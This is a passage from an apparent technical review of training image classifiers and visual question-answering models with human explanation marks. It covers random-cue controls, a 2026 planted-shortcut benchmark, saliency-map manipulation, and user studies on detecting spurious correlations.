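The gain remained when the content of the human marks was replaced and everything else stayed the same, which is evidence that the content didn't produce it. Reversed cues are a particularly severe test because they push the network towards the objects people found least useful. Cues that change on every pass contain no stable pattern to learn, so the gain can't come from one set of random marks that happened to be useful. All these versions add a demand that interferes with fitting the training answers, and the zeroing rule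 achieves a similar gain while doing little else.

Human cues and random cues could still reach the same score in different ways. Shrestha and colleagues checked by counting the test questions that two versions both got right or both got wrong. For both methods, the version trained on human cues agreed with the versions trained on other cues on 90% to 92% of questions, and with the baseline on 84% (HINT) and 86% (SCR). The researchers took this as a sign that the versions work in much the same way. However, the HINT versions trained on irrelevant and random cues agreed with one another on 94% to 97% of questions, so the human cues may have had a small effect of their own.

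The breakdown by question type suggests the same. On questions that are neither yes/no nor counting, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, against 47.2% for the baseline. The random version made up the difference on yes/no questions, so the overall scores match. The human cues therefore probably had some value, but on these questions they added less than a point over the baseline.

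These results also show the limits of shift tests such as VQA-CP. A higher score can mean that a network has stopped using the shortcut and started using the picture, or only that it guesses less confidently. The two are especially hard to tell apart on VQA-CP because its answer frequencies are often nearly reversed between training and test, which rewards relying less on the shortcut for any reason. If the cause has been fixed, the network should also keep most of its accuracy when the frequencies stay the same. On the standard dataset, HINT and SCR with human cues both scored 61.3%, down from 64.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain there, but they had continued training on the whole dataset, not only on the questions with attention maps.

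*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes VQA-CP as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Nearly all the published methods tested on VQA-CP had been designed specifically to do well on it.

### When relevant marks beat random ones

Shrestha and colleagues found that human cues improved grounding somewhat. HINT's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.10 with human cues and 0.05 to 0.06 with random cues, compared with 0.01 in the baseline. SCR's correlation was higher with irrelevant cues than with relevant ones, which is hard to explain. They argued that better grounding had not caused the better scores, but they still thought grounding was worth pursuing.

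Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, built a method for which the content of the marks does matter. It adds four objectives to ordinary training, including one for answering correctly when the network sees only the marked objects. They tested it on three datasets with changed answer frequencies:

| Accuracy on the shifted test | Computer-drawn scenes | Photographs with object labels | Photographs with human attention maps |
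|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| No marks, random objects hidden in training | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS also beat the baseline by 1.2 to 3.0 points when the answer frequencies stayed the same, so it did not sacrifice ordinary accuracy. One would expect this if the marks were really helping.

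Random marks left the network worse off than no marks, so they aren't a neutral comparison here. When the same random objects stay hidden throughout training, the network often has to answer without the evidence it needs. Hiding different random objects each time is a fairer control. VisFIS still beat that control by 4.7 points on the drawn scenes, where a program had marked the relevant objects exactly. This was its largest gain. Its smallest, 1.9 points, was on photographs with human attention maps.

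Only some parts of VisFIS needed accurate marks. Ying and colleagues randomized the marks for one objective at a time on the drawn scenes. Random marks for the objective of answering from the marked objects cut accuracy from 43.8% to 36.7%. With random marks for the penalty on unmarked objects, the objective most similar to the penalty in the plant study, accuracy was 44.2%.

They also examined whether better explanations go with better answers. The network's answer was right about 90% of the time when its explanation was both highly plausible and faithful, but about 12.5% of the time when the explanation was faithful but implausible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. Across about 100 trained networks, accuracy on ordinary test data predicted accuracy on shifted data with a correlation of 0.86, and adding their measures of right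 reasoning did not improve the prediction (0.85).

### Missing objects and stricter tests

A network can't use a relevant object that the detector missed. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of the training questions in their experiments on GQA, a dataset of photographs with detailed object labels, had correct descriptions of all the relevant objects. When they corrected the training descriptions and tested on out-of-distribution questions whose relevant objects the detector had found, UpDn's gain from VisFIS grew from 1.7 points to 6.3. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6, and SCR's gain grew from 0.2 to 1.8.

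This reply is partly fair, since the network learns nothing useful from a human mark on a wrongly described object. But correcting the descriptions raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any guidance, slightly more than VisFIS then added. Reich and Schultz also found no consistent benefit on the questions with human attention maps, and they did not repeat the random-cue control.

Their second paper that year, Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, deals with the test. They altered which objects a network could see, to find out whether its answers relied on the relevant ones. On VQA-CP, UpDn answered 36.2% of questions correctly with poor grounding and only 14.2% correctly with good grounding. (These add up to more than its usual accuracy because the check accepted any answer that at least one of ten people had given.)

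They then built a test that is much harder to pass without using the picture. It keeps the question but edits the picture's description, so that a cat becomes a dog or a bird and the right answer changes too. UpDn scored 40.1% before the edits and 16.3% after. Repairing the object descriptions in its training data raised the second figure to 64.4% without changing the answer frequencies. Correct answers with poor grounding made up only 2.9% of the total, so this gain is much better evidence that the repair fixed a cause than a higher score on VQA-CP would be.

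Experiments with newer models have again had mixed results. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that handles pictures and text, to direct its attention to labeled regions. Only two of the label sources it tried did better than training on the answers alone. In *Foveated Reasoning* (2026), a model learned to choose which parts of a picture to view in high resolution. Boxes drawn by another model led to an average accuracy of 62.3%, and boxes drawn by people to 59.6%. The suggested reason is that people draw a tight box around what seems relevant to them, while a model may do better with more context or several glimpses.

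Marks that change a model's attention can also transfer their errors to the model. *QCAP-VQA* (2026) used automatic region labels to train models that answer questions about medical images. For a question about the spleen, the labels put 64% of their weight on the liver and 1.2% on the spleen. One closely supervised model then put 85% of its attention on the liver. A doctor who marked the wrong organ could presumably have the same effect, but the evidence covers only 15 pairs of questions, and an answer does not necessarily depend on the model's attention.

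## A 2026 test of corrected explanations on planted shortcuts

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues published a benchmark for telling whether a human mark has changed what a network uses or only how its explanation map looks. This is hard to determine with natural photographs. They planted known shortcuts in the training images, trained networks using the same mask in four different ways, and measured behaviour and explanations separately. A program supplied exact masks, so the experiment tests the effect of training with a perfect correction, not whether people would provide one.

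### Clothing on photographs

Each image shows an item from Fashion-MNIST, resized, rotated and placed at random on a small photograph from another standard collection, CIFAR-10. The network has to name the kind of clothing, out of ten. One version of the dataset has no shortcut, and the other three have one each:

- Patch: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, like the markers in some medical images.
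- Background: the type of photograph, so that trousers might usually appear in front of ships.
- Colour: a tint over the whole image, like the differences between scanners or laboratories.

The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set kept that rate. In the other, the shift test, the shortcut was random, so it matched 10% of the time across ten classes. The main results come from ResNet18, a conventional image network trained from scratch. A pretrained transformer started out stronger and had less to gain, but showed the same overall pattern.

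The uncorrected networks learned the shortcuts. As the match rate rose, they scored higher on the training-like test and lower on the shift test, especially with patches and tints.

### Four uses of one mask

The four objectives come from VisFIS, the 2022 method for answering questions about pictures. Each adds a term to the usual loss:

total loss = error on the labels + λ × extra term

Two of them change what the network sees during training:

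- Sufficiency shows the network a copy of the image with only the object, on a plain background of average colour, and penalises wrong answers on it.
- Uncertainty shows a copy with a circle covering the object and penalises the network unless it spreads its confidence evenly over the ten classes. The circle hides the object's outline, which would otherwise give the answer away.

The other two act on the explanation. They take the gradient map, which shows how fast the score for the right class changes with each pixel, and scale it so that its weights sum to 1.

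- Invariance penalises the share of the map that lies outside the object. If 30% of the weight is on the patch, the extra term is 0.3.
- Alignment penalises any mismatch between the map and the mask, using 1 minus their cosine similarity. Suppose the object covers 100 pixels and the map puts all its weight on one of them. Invariance adds nothing, because that pixel is inside the object, but Alignment adds 0.9.

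For each objective, the researchers tried five values of λ from 0.05 to 1 and reported the one with the best accuracy on the shift test. This slightly inflates the results for all four objectives, since the best of five will include some luck. A team without a shift test couldn't choose λ this way.

### Accuracy and reliance

Sufficiency helped most, and the largest average improvement on the shift test was 4.8 points. Its gains were clearest with patches and with backgrounds that nearly always matched. Invariance and Alignment gained at most 1.6 points on average. Uncertainty rarely helped, and combining all four often did worse than using the best one alone. None of them made a noteworthy difference on images without a shortcut, which is reasonable because there was nothing to correct.

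To find out what the networks were using, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images containing only the object or only the shortcut, and defined

foreground preference = accuracy on object-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

Suppose that, when objects and shortcuts are shown separately, an uncorrected network identifies 50% of the objects and gives the matching answer for 90% of the shortcuts. Its preference is 50 − 90 = −40. If a correction changes these figures to 70% and 30%, the preference rises to +40. A correction that changed them to 45% and 30% would also raise the preference, to +15, even though the network would recognise fewer objects. Uncertainty sometimes had this kind of effect, so both accuracies need checking as well as the difference.

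By this measure, the uncorrected network relied mainly on the patch even when it matched only half the time. Sufficiency produced the most consistent shift towards the object. However, it trains the network on objects against a plain average background, and the object-only test uses the same kind of image, so some of its improvement may come from practice with the format. The shift test uses full images, so it is better evidence that behaviour changed.

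The benchmark also lacks a control with wrong masks, the test that overturned the 2019 results on answering questions about images. The researchers suggest training towards deliberately uninformative masks as future work.

Colour resisted correction because the tint also covers the object. Cutting away the background leaves a tinted shirt, and a network can detect the tint from the shirt as easily as from the whole picture. Penalising attribution outside the object has the same weakness. As with the sugar beet leaves, the instruction "use the object" is correct but leaves open which property of the object to use.

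Accuracy on training-like data often fell when accuracy on the shift test rose. As with the hospital tag in the earlier worked example, a network that stops using the patch loses the correct answers that depended on the patch.

### Better maps

The researchers measured plausibility mainly as the share of a map's weight inside the object. Invariance and Alignment raised it by up to 14 points on average. For the plain gradient map, this measure is 1 minus the quantity that Invariance minimises, so successful training almost guarantees an improvement there. Small values of λ were enough to change the maps, and larger ones had little further effect.

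Explanation methods that training did not target are more informative. Two that also use gradients improved similarly. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, showed smaller and less consistent improvements, as did LIME and SHAP, which fit a simple model to the network's responses. If the networks had thoroughly switched to using the object, every reasonable method should show it.

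For fidelity, the researchers replaced pixels with an average value in steps, once starting with the most highlighted and once with the least. At each step they recorded whether the network kept its original answer (1) or changed it (0), and calculated

fidelity = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Lᵢ is the result at step *i* when the least highlighted pixels go first, Mᵢ is the result when the most highlighted go first, and *n* is the number of steps. A good map should give the strongest highlighting to the pixels that change the answer, so early steps count most. With 20 steps, a difference at the first step has a weight of 1 and a difference at the tenth has a weight of about 0.17.

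Fidelity did not track behaviour or plausibility. When the background matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved both accuracy on the shift test and reliance on the object, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. When the patch matched 95% of the time and all four objectives were combined, accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had shifted further towards the clothes than the network's behaviour had. High fidelity doesn't show that a model is sound, because an accurate map of a network that uses the patch will highlight the patch.

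### Earlier evidence from X-rays

Viviano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. They began with artificial images in which the network had to tell one cross from two, while a box in a bottom corner also indicated the answer. The box changed sides between training and testing, so a network that used it got every test image wrong. Networks with better maps generally performed better. The one exception was a network trained with everything except the crosses scrambled, which did well on the test although its map still highlighted the box.

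The relationship disappeared on real X-rays. In the test for enlarged hearts described earlier, scrambling the edges of the training images raised the AUC most, although it lowered the map's overlap with the permitted region from 0.40 to 0.38. A method that penalised differences between the network's internal responses to full and masked images raised the overlap to 0.62 but the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73. Scores varied so much between training runs that it is uncertain which method did better, but the overlap clearly predicted performance poorly.

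These experiments also show why a lower ordinary score shouldn't count as evidence of success. When neither hospital had more of the disease, the penalty on internal responses cut the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63. In a separate pneumonia test, also without a planted link, scrambling everything outside the marked region cut the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50. Neither test had a planted shortcut to remove, so the corrections had damaged the networks. A team that sees its ordinary score fall needs a shift test to know whether it has removed a shortcut or useful evidence.

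Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular region of the input. A network can learn a feature inside the permitted region that also responds to something outside it.

### How a map can look right

A classifier calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

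pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function *g* of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because exp(*g*) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax. But it changes how sensitive each logit is to each pixel, so a map made from logit gradients can look completely different while the network outputs the same probabilities.

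A hypothetical network distinguishes shirts from boots. The shade of the patch, *s*, is 0.5 for shirts and −0.5 for boots in training, and *o* is the brightness of the clothing.

shirt logit = 3*s*, boot logit = −3*s*

The probability of "shirt" is 1 / (1 + exp(−6*s*)), which is 95% when *s* is 0.5. The map for "shirt" has a slope of 3 on the patch and 0 on the clothing, so all its weight is on the patch.

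Adding 27*o* to both logits makes the slope on the clothing 27 and puts 90% of the map's weight on the clothing. Subtracting 3|*s*| from both logits as well removes the patch from the map for whichever class the network predicts. The map is now perfect, but the difference between the logits is still 6*s*. Changing the patch from 0.5 to −0.5 without changing the shirt still lowers the probability of "shirt" from 95% to 5%.

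The saliency maps in the 2026 benchmark used logits, so this could have happened there. Ross's original penalty uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which *g* doesn't affect. But any penalty on a slope is limited because, as mentioned earlier, a slope describes only small changes. Suppose the probability of "shirt" is 1 / (1 + exp(−20*s*)). At the training values of 0.5 and −0.5, the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.0009, so a squared penalty with a weight of 1,000 would add only 0.0008 to the loss. Yet changing the patch from one value to the other reverses the answer almost completely, because the curve is steep between them.

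Networks can learn to produce misleading explanations if training rewards it. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained to produce gradient maps that highlight an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner. These networks classified as accurately as ones with ordinary training, and their Grad-CAM maps became uninterpretable too. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that for any classifier, another exists that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily different maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers have also built a model that discriminates on real data but gets innocent-looking explanations from both LIME and SHAP.

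These manipulations are all deliberate, so they show only what is possible. The 2026 benchmark doesn't establish that its networks used either mechanism, and its results for other explanation methods are hard to interpret on this point. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP also used logits there, so a simple addition like 27*o* should have improved them too, but they improved only weakly. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank image and should therefore detect a step, yet it improved similarly to the plain gradient.

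### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, proposed a remedy for penalties that measure the slope only at the training values. Their method, R4, penalises the largest slope it can find when the marked pixels vary within some distance ε:

loss = error on the labels + λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here *m* is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, ∇f is the set of slopes, and ξ is the change to the image. In the step example, an ε just over 0.5 is enough to reach the middle of the curve, where the slope is 5 instead of 0.0009. A network that is flat only at the training values therefore no longer avoids the penalty.

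A small penalty also limits how much the marked pixels can affect the output. If the slope stays below δ throughout the neighbourhood, changing those pixels by ε can't change the output by more than δ × ε. The paper derives a looser limit by assuming that a limit on the slope also limits the curvature, which isn't true in general and isn't needed for the limit given here. The guarantee covers only changes of up to ε in the pixels that someone marked.

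Finding the true maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. One samples random changes and keeps the worst, another searches for a bad change step by step, and the third calculates an upper bound on the slope. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy on any group of inputs, in percent. In the skin lesion data, for example, one group is harmless lesions without a coloured patch beside them.

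| | Ordinary training | Ross's penalty | Best earlier method | R4, random | R4, search | R4, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, planted patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images, planted patch | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews, planted name | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Skin lesions, natural patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
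| Plant images | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

In the film reviews, every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". The best version of R4 beat the earlier methods on all five datasets. The margins on the natural images are uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. On the plant images, the standard deviation was 21 points for Ross's penalty and 29 for the random version of R4.

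An appendix to the paper reports what may be its most important result for human correction. Most of these methods also penalise large parameters, which makes a network smoother everywhere, including in areas nobody has marked. When Ghitu and colleagues kept that penalty at its usual strength and removed masks, the worst-group accuracy of the methods that used it hardly changed. They suspect that this general smoothing, more than the masks, produced much of the robustness that earlier papers reported. On the digits, the upper-bound version of R4 didn't need the smoothing. It kept its accuracy with most of the masks missing and failed only when there were none, which is good evidence that the masks' content mattered.

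That version also has drawbacks. Its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the size of the network, and its bounds become too loose to be useful on large networks. Masks that extended onto the relevant part of the image did the most harm, while masks that were too small did very little harm. When marking images for R4, it is therefore safer to make masks too small than too large.

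Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, identify a different problem: the label error and the explanation penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions. Their method alternates between training on the labels as usual and adjusting one added layer so that its features for the full image resemble those for the marked part alone. They trained networks to distinguish simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads, then tested them on triangles and circles. With 50 training images, average accuracy was 59% for ordinary training, 62% for Ross's penalty and 77% for their method. With 1,000 images, the figures were 85%, 82% and 92%. In a further test with planted squares, their method again did best on clean images. Like Sufficiency, it lets the network process the marked evidence alone. However, the networks were small and the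 pictures mostly very simple.

The R4 experiments didn't compare R4 with Sufficiency or any other method that trains on object-only images, and the 2026 benchmark didn't include R4. It is therefore unclear whether a better penalty on explanations can match the simpler approach of removing the shortcut from the training images.

### More than one shortcut

Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing some shortcuts can make a network rely more on others. Li and colleagues had found this with pictures of city and country cars, where correcting for the background increased reliance on the object beside the car. When four methods instead received labels only for that object, reliance on the background increased, and the accuracy lost to a mismatched background grew from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2.

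Which shortcut gets corrected can depend on when in training someone inspects the network. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the neighbouring object in 60.6%. After two passes, the figures were 71.2% and 71.8%. One automatic method infers the shortcut from a partly trained network and then corrects for it. When it used the network from the first pass, the loss was 4.2 points from a mismatched background and 24.7 from a mismatched object. When it used the network from the second pass, the losses were 21.5 and 6.8. Likewise, a person inspecting explanations might well correct for the background after the first pass but for the object after the second.

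Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to test pictures lowered a common network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised a retrained version's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. Training to reduce reliance on texture, or on backgrounds, increased this gain to 36 points. This is weaker evidence of substitution than the car experiment provides, because ImageNet's test set has only 50 pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

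The paper's own method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that decides how much weight each layer gets. On the cars, it reduced the loss from a mismatched background to 2.1 points and from a mismatched object to 2.7. When both were mismatched, the loss was 5.9 points, compared with 69.2 for ordinary training. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone has to name every type of shortcut in advance.

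An object mask requires less of the person because it excludes everything outside the object at once. A mask around the car would rule out both the background and the object beside it, even if nobody had noticed that either was a shortcut. The 2026 benchmark planted only one shortcut at a time, so it can't show how well a mask works when there are several. A mask also doesn't protect against a watermark, texture or tint on the object itself.

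## Whether people notice a shortcut nobody has told them about

In most of the image experiments described so far, a program that knew where the shortcut was drew the masks. People who receive a trained model usually don't know this, and they can correct only a dependence they have identified. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with networks that had learned planted shortcuts. Its motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-ray.

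### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The networks sorted hand X-rays by bone maturity, knee X-rays by arthritis severity, and photographs of dogs by breed. The researchers altered the training images of one class using one of three signals: a hospital tag, a striped pattern, or a blurred background. For instance, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they took images that lacked it and that the network had put in some other class. They then added the signal and calculated

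spurious score = number of images that switch to the linked class / number of images altered

If the tag moves 180 of 200 X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

Anyone who already suspects the tag can run this test without looking at an explanation. Explanations therefore have most to offer someone who has no suspicion to test. The researchers tried three kinds:

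- Saliency maps from four methods. One of these, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept affects the score for a class. Someone has to choose the concept and collect example images of it, such as X-rays with tags.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given image.

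They compared saliency maps with an index of visual similarity on which identical maps score 1. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the scores for plain gradient maps of hand X-rays:

| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut (higher is better) | Faulty network's map of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal map showing only the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.21 |
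| Cause for concern (lower is better) | Faulty and clean networks' maps of images without the shortcut | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | Faulty and clean networks' maps of images with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Someone who knew about the tag and looked at a tagged X-ray would probably see it highlighted. The blur was hard to find even for someone who knew about it.

The "cause for concern" measure simulates a person who sees only images without the shortcut. A high score would mean that the faulty network's maps look like a clean network's. The score for the tag is fairly low, so the maps did differ, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they would not reveal an unknown tag. The score is weak support for this conclusion, but the conclusion is reasonable because an engineer has no clean network for comparison and could hardly infer a missing tag from a slightly unusual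 map of a hand. The maps of two clean networks might also differ by this much.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested those concepts, but not reliance on the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV ranked these similarly for faulty and clean networks. Influence functions ranked training images, and more of the top-ranked images contained the signal when the network was faulty. But a person would have to start from an image containing the signal and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

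### With and without a warning

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed network was ready to deploy, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. A random half of the design told participants about possible shortcuts, and the other half did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, warning |
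|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants did not conclusively reject the faulty networks without a warning, whichever explanation they saw. When they were warned, only those who saw TCAV did.

Even so, all three types of explanation lowered unwarned participants' median rating of faulty networks from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating only for faulty networks. Influence functions also lowered it for clean networks, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. A rating of 3 may be enough to make a team investigate further, but the team still wouldn't know what to correct.

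The success of TCAV with a warning is also uncertain. The warning lowered the median rating by one point for both faulty and clean networks, so the gap between them stayed the same. On these figures, the warning made people stricter but no better at telling the two apart. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement.

### What people based their judgements on

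In an earlier experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with each network's answers and saliency maps. Some networks had learned to use the background, and others had different faults, such as wrong labels in their training data or a final layer reset to random values.

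Participants firmly rejected the networks with other faults, mostly because their answers were visibly wrong. The network that used the background got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of map, while a normal network got 4, 4 and 3. Most participants said that its maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended selling the network.

People who judge a network by its answers will mostly miss a shortcut, as with the hospital tag in the earlier worked example. The researchers caution that people may have relied on the answers because they could judge dog breeds themselves. On an unfamiliar task, people might pay more attention to the maps, but they would also know less about what the maps should highlight.

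Even when people know that an answer is wrong, a saliency map may not help them understand why. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 crowd workers pictures that a network had misclassified, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the network's wrong answer from five options. In the first experiment, workers who saw saliency maps were right 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw none. The figures were 63% and 73% in the second experiment, which used the same 200 pictures for both groups and kept the workers separate.

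The loss was larger for errors that seemed to come from the background, even though maps ought to help most with these. One example is a bathroom labelled "shower curtain" when no curtain was visible. On 18 such pictures in the second experiment, accuracy was 41% with maps and 59% without.

The result probably overstates the harm that one good map would do, because workers saw five maps at once. The four wrong options were also random labels from a list of 1,000, so a worker could often succeed by choosing the label that best fit the picture or its setting. The maps may have distracted people from doing this, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the maps helped them reason about what the network had used.

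### Alarms about shortcuts the model doesn't use

A person inspecting maps can also find a shortcut that isn't there. In their dog-breed experiments, Adebayo and colleagues compared each network's gradient map of a tagged picture with an ideal map showing only the tag. The faulty network's map scored 0.71 for similarity, and the clean network's scored 0.76 even though the clean network hardly used the tag. A person who saw the clean network's map would therefore have had the same reason to object as someone who saw the faulty network's.

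Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined this problem with a translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut.
- It was on half of each.
- There was no watermark.

The networks in the first group learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both tests.

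Five saliency methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark for all three groups. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained at least 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly respond to whatever stands out in the picture, and that researchers should re-examine earlier cases in which a map seemed to expose a shortcut.

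Some highlights on clean networks may have been accurate. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on pictures without one and 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so the watermark did disturb them slightly. But a person looking for a shortcut would take the map to show that the network had learned to rely on the watermark, not that the watermark slightly disturbed it.

If someone wrongly concludes that a network uses a watermark, penalising the network for using it may improve the next explanation map without fixing anything.

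### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more evidence of unknown shortcuts than the earlier 2022 study suggested. They first criticised that study's measures. In a synthetic test, ideal saliency maps scored 1.00 on the known-shortcut measure, but maps of random noise scored 0.97, so a high score does not necessarily mean that an explanation is informative.

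Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier. For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty network. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would score 0.5.

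On two datasets of simple shapes, saliency maps scored between 0.72 and 1.00, influential training examples between 0.68 and 0.89, and extracted concepts between 0.57 and 0.74. On one dataset, the classifier identified faulty networks at least 98% of the time from maps of images from other classes that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

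This is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces in explanations, but the classifier's task was very different from a person's. The classifier learned from labelled explanations of many networks with the same planted signal, while a person usually has one network and no labelled examples. Someone had to know the shortcut to create the training data. Each signal also had its own classifier, so the main experiments don't show that a classifier trained on stripes would detect a tag.

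The classifier also outputs only "faulty" or "clean". That could be a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cue, so people can't tell from it which region to mark or which concept to delete.

### Seeing a dependence without objecting to it

Some recent studies make the dependence much easier to see. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, told 59 participants that an AI had judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation consisted of five other pictures that supposedly affected the AI in the same way. If the AI was using the background, all five had the same background as the original; otherwise, their backgrounds varied.

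A training video had warned participants that overly similar pictures raised doubts about whether the AI would work elsewhere. They still rated the AI about equally on a 100-point scale when the background stayed the same (55.0) and when it varied (53.6). Only five people rated it at least five points higher with varied backgrounds, while 14 rated it at least five points higher with the same background and 40 gave ratings less than five points apart. When the pictures varied in the person's distance from the tracks, which does affect danger, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

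Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question, whether the background matters to danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. The AI was simulated, and the participants were not railway experts. Participants also rated how well the AI performed instead of searching for faults, so asking them directly to find irrelevant features might have produced better results. But a general warning about robustness was not enough to make most people object to a repeated background.

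How an explanation presents a dependence also matters. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explicitly stated the size and direction of each feature's effect. The charts helped people understand what the model did considerably more than they helped them recognize that it might be wrong. Understanding rose by 0.68 standard deviations, while perceived bias rose by only 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26.

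Other tools look for recurring concepts and leave the judgement to a person. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) grouped the moments that explanations highlighted across many recordings. The groups revealed that a classifier used laughter to predict applause. Reviewing groups instead of one explanation at a time should make an unexpected cue easier to spot.

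*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark the concepts a model should not use. Participants read a general explanation of shortcuts, with the example of a network that recognises wolves by the snow around them, but were not told which concepts were shortcuts. The researchers had added possible shortcuts to one model's list of concepts, and recognising a bad concept on a list is easier than discovering one that nobody has thought to include.

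### Starting from groups of errors

A person can also start from the model's mistakes. Slice discovery tools search for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which a model makes many errors. A person then looks at a slice and guesses what its inputs have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's guesses about a model's failures were right. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of photographs. Each group contained a particular object, such as a train or a giraffe, and the students described the kind of photograph in which they thought a network failed to detect it. The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

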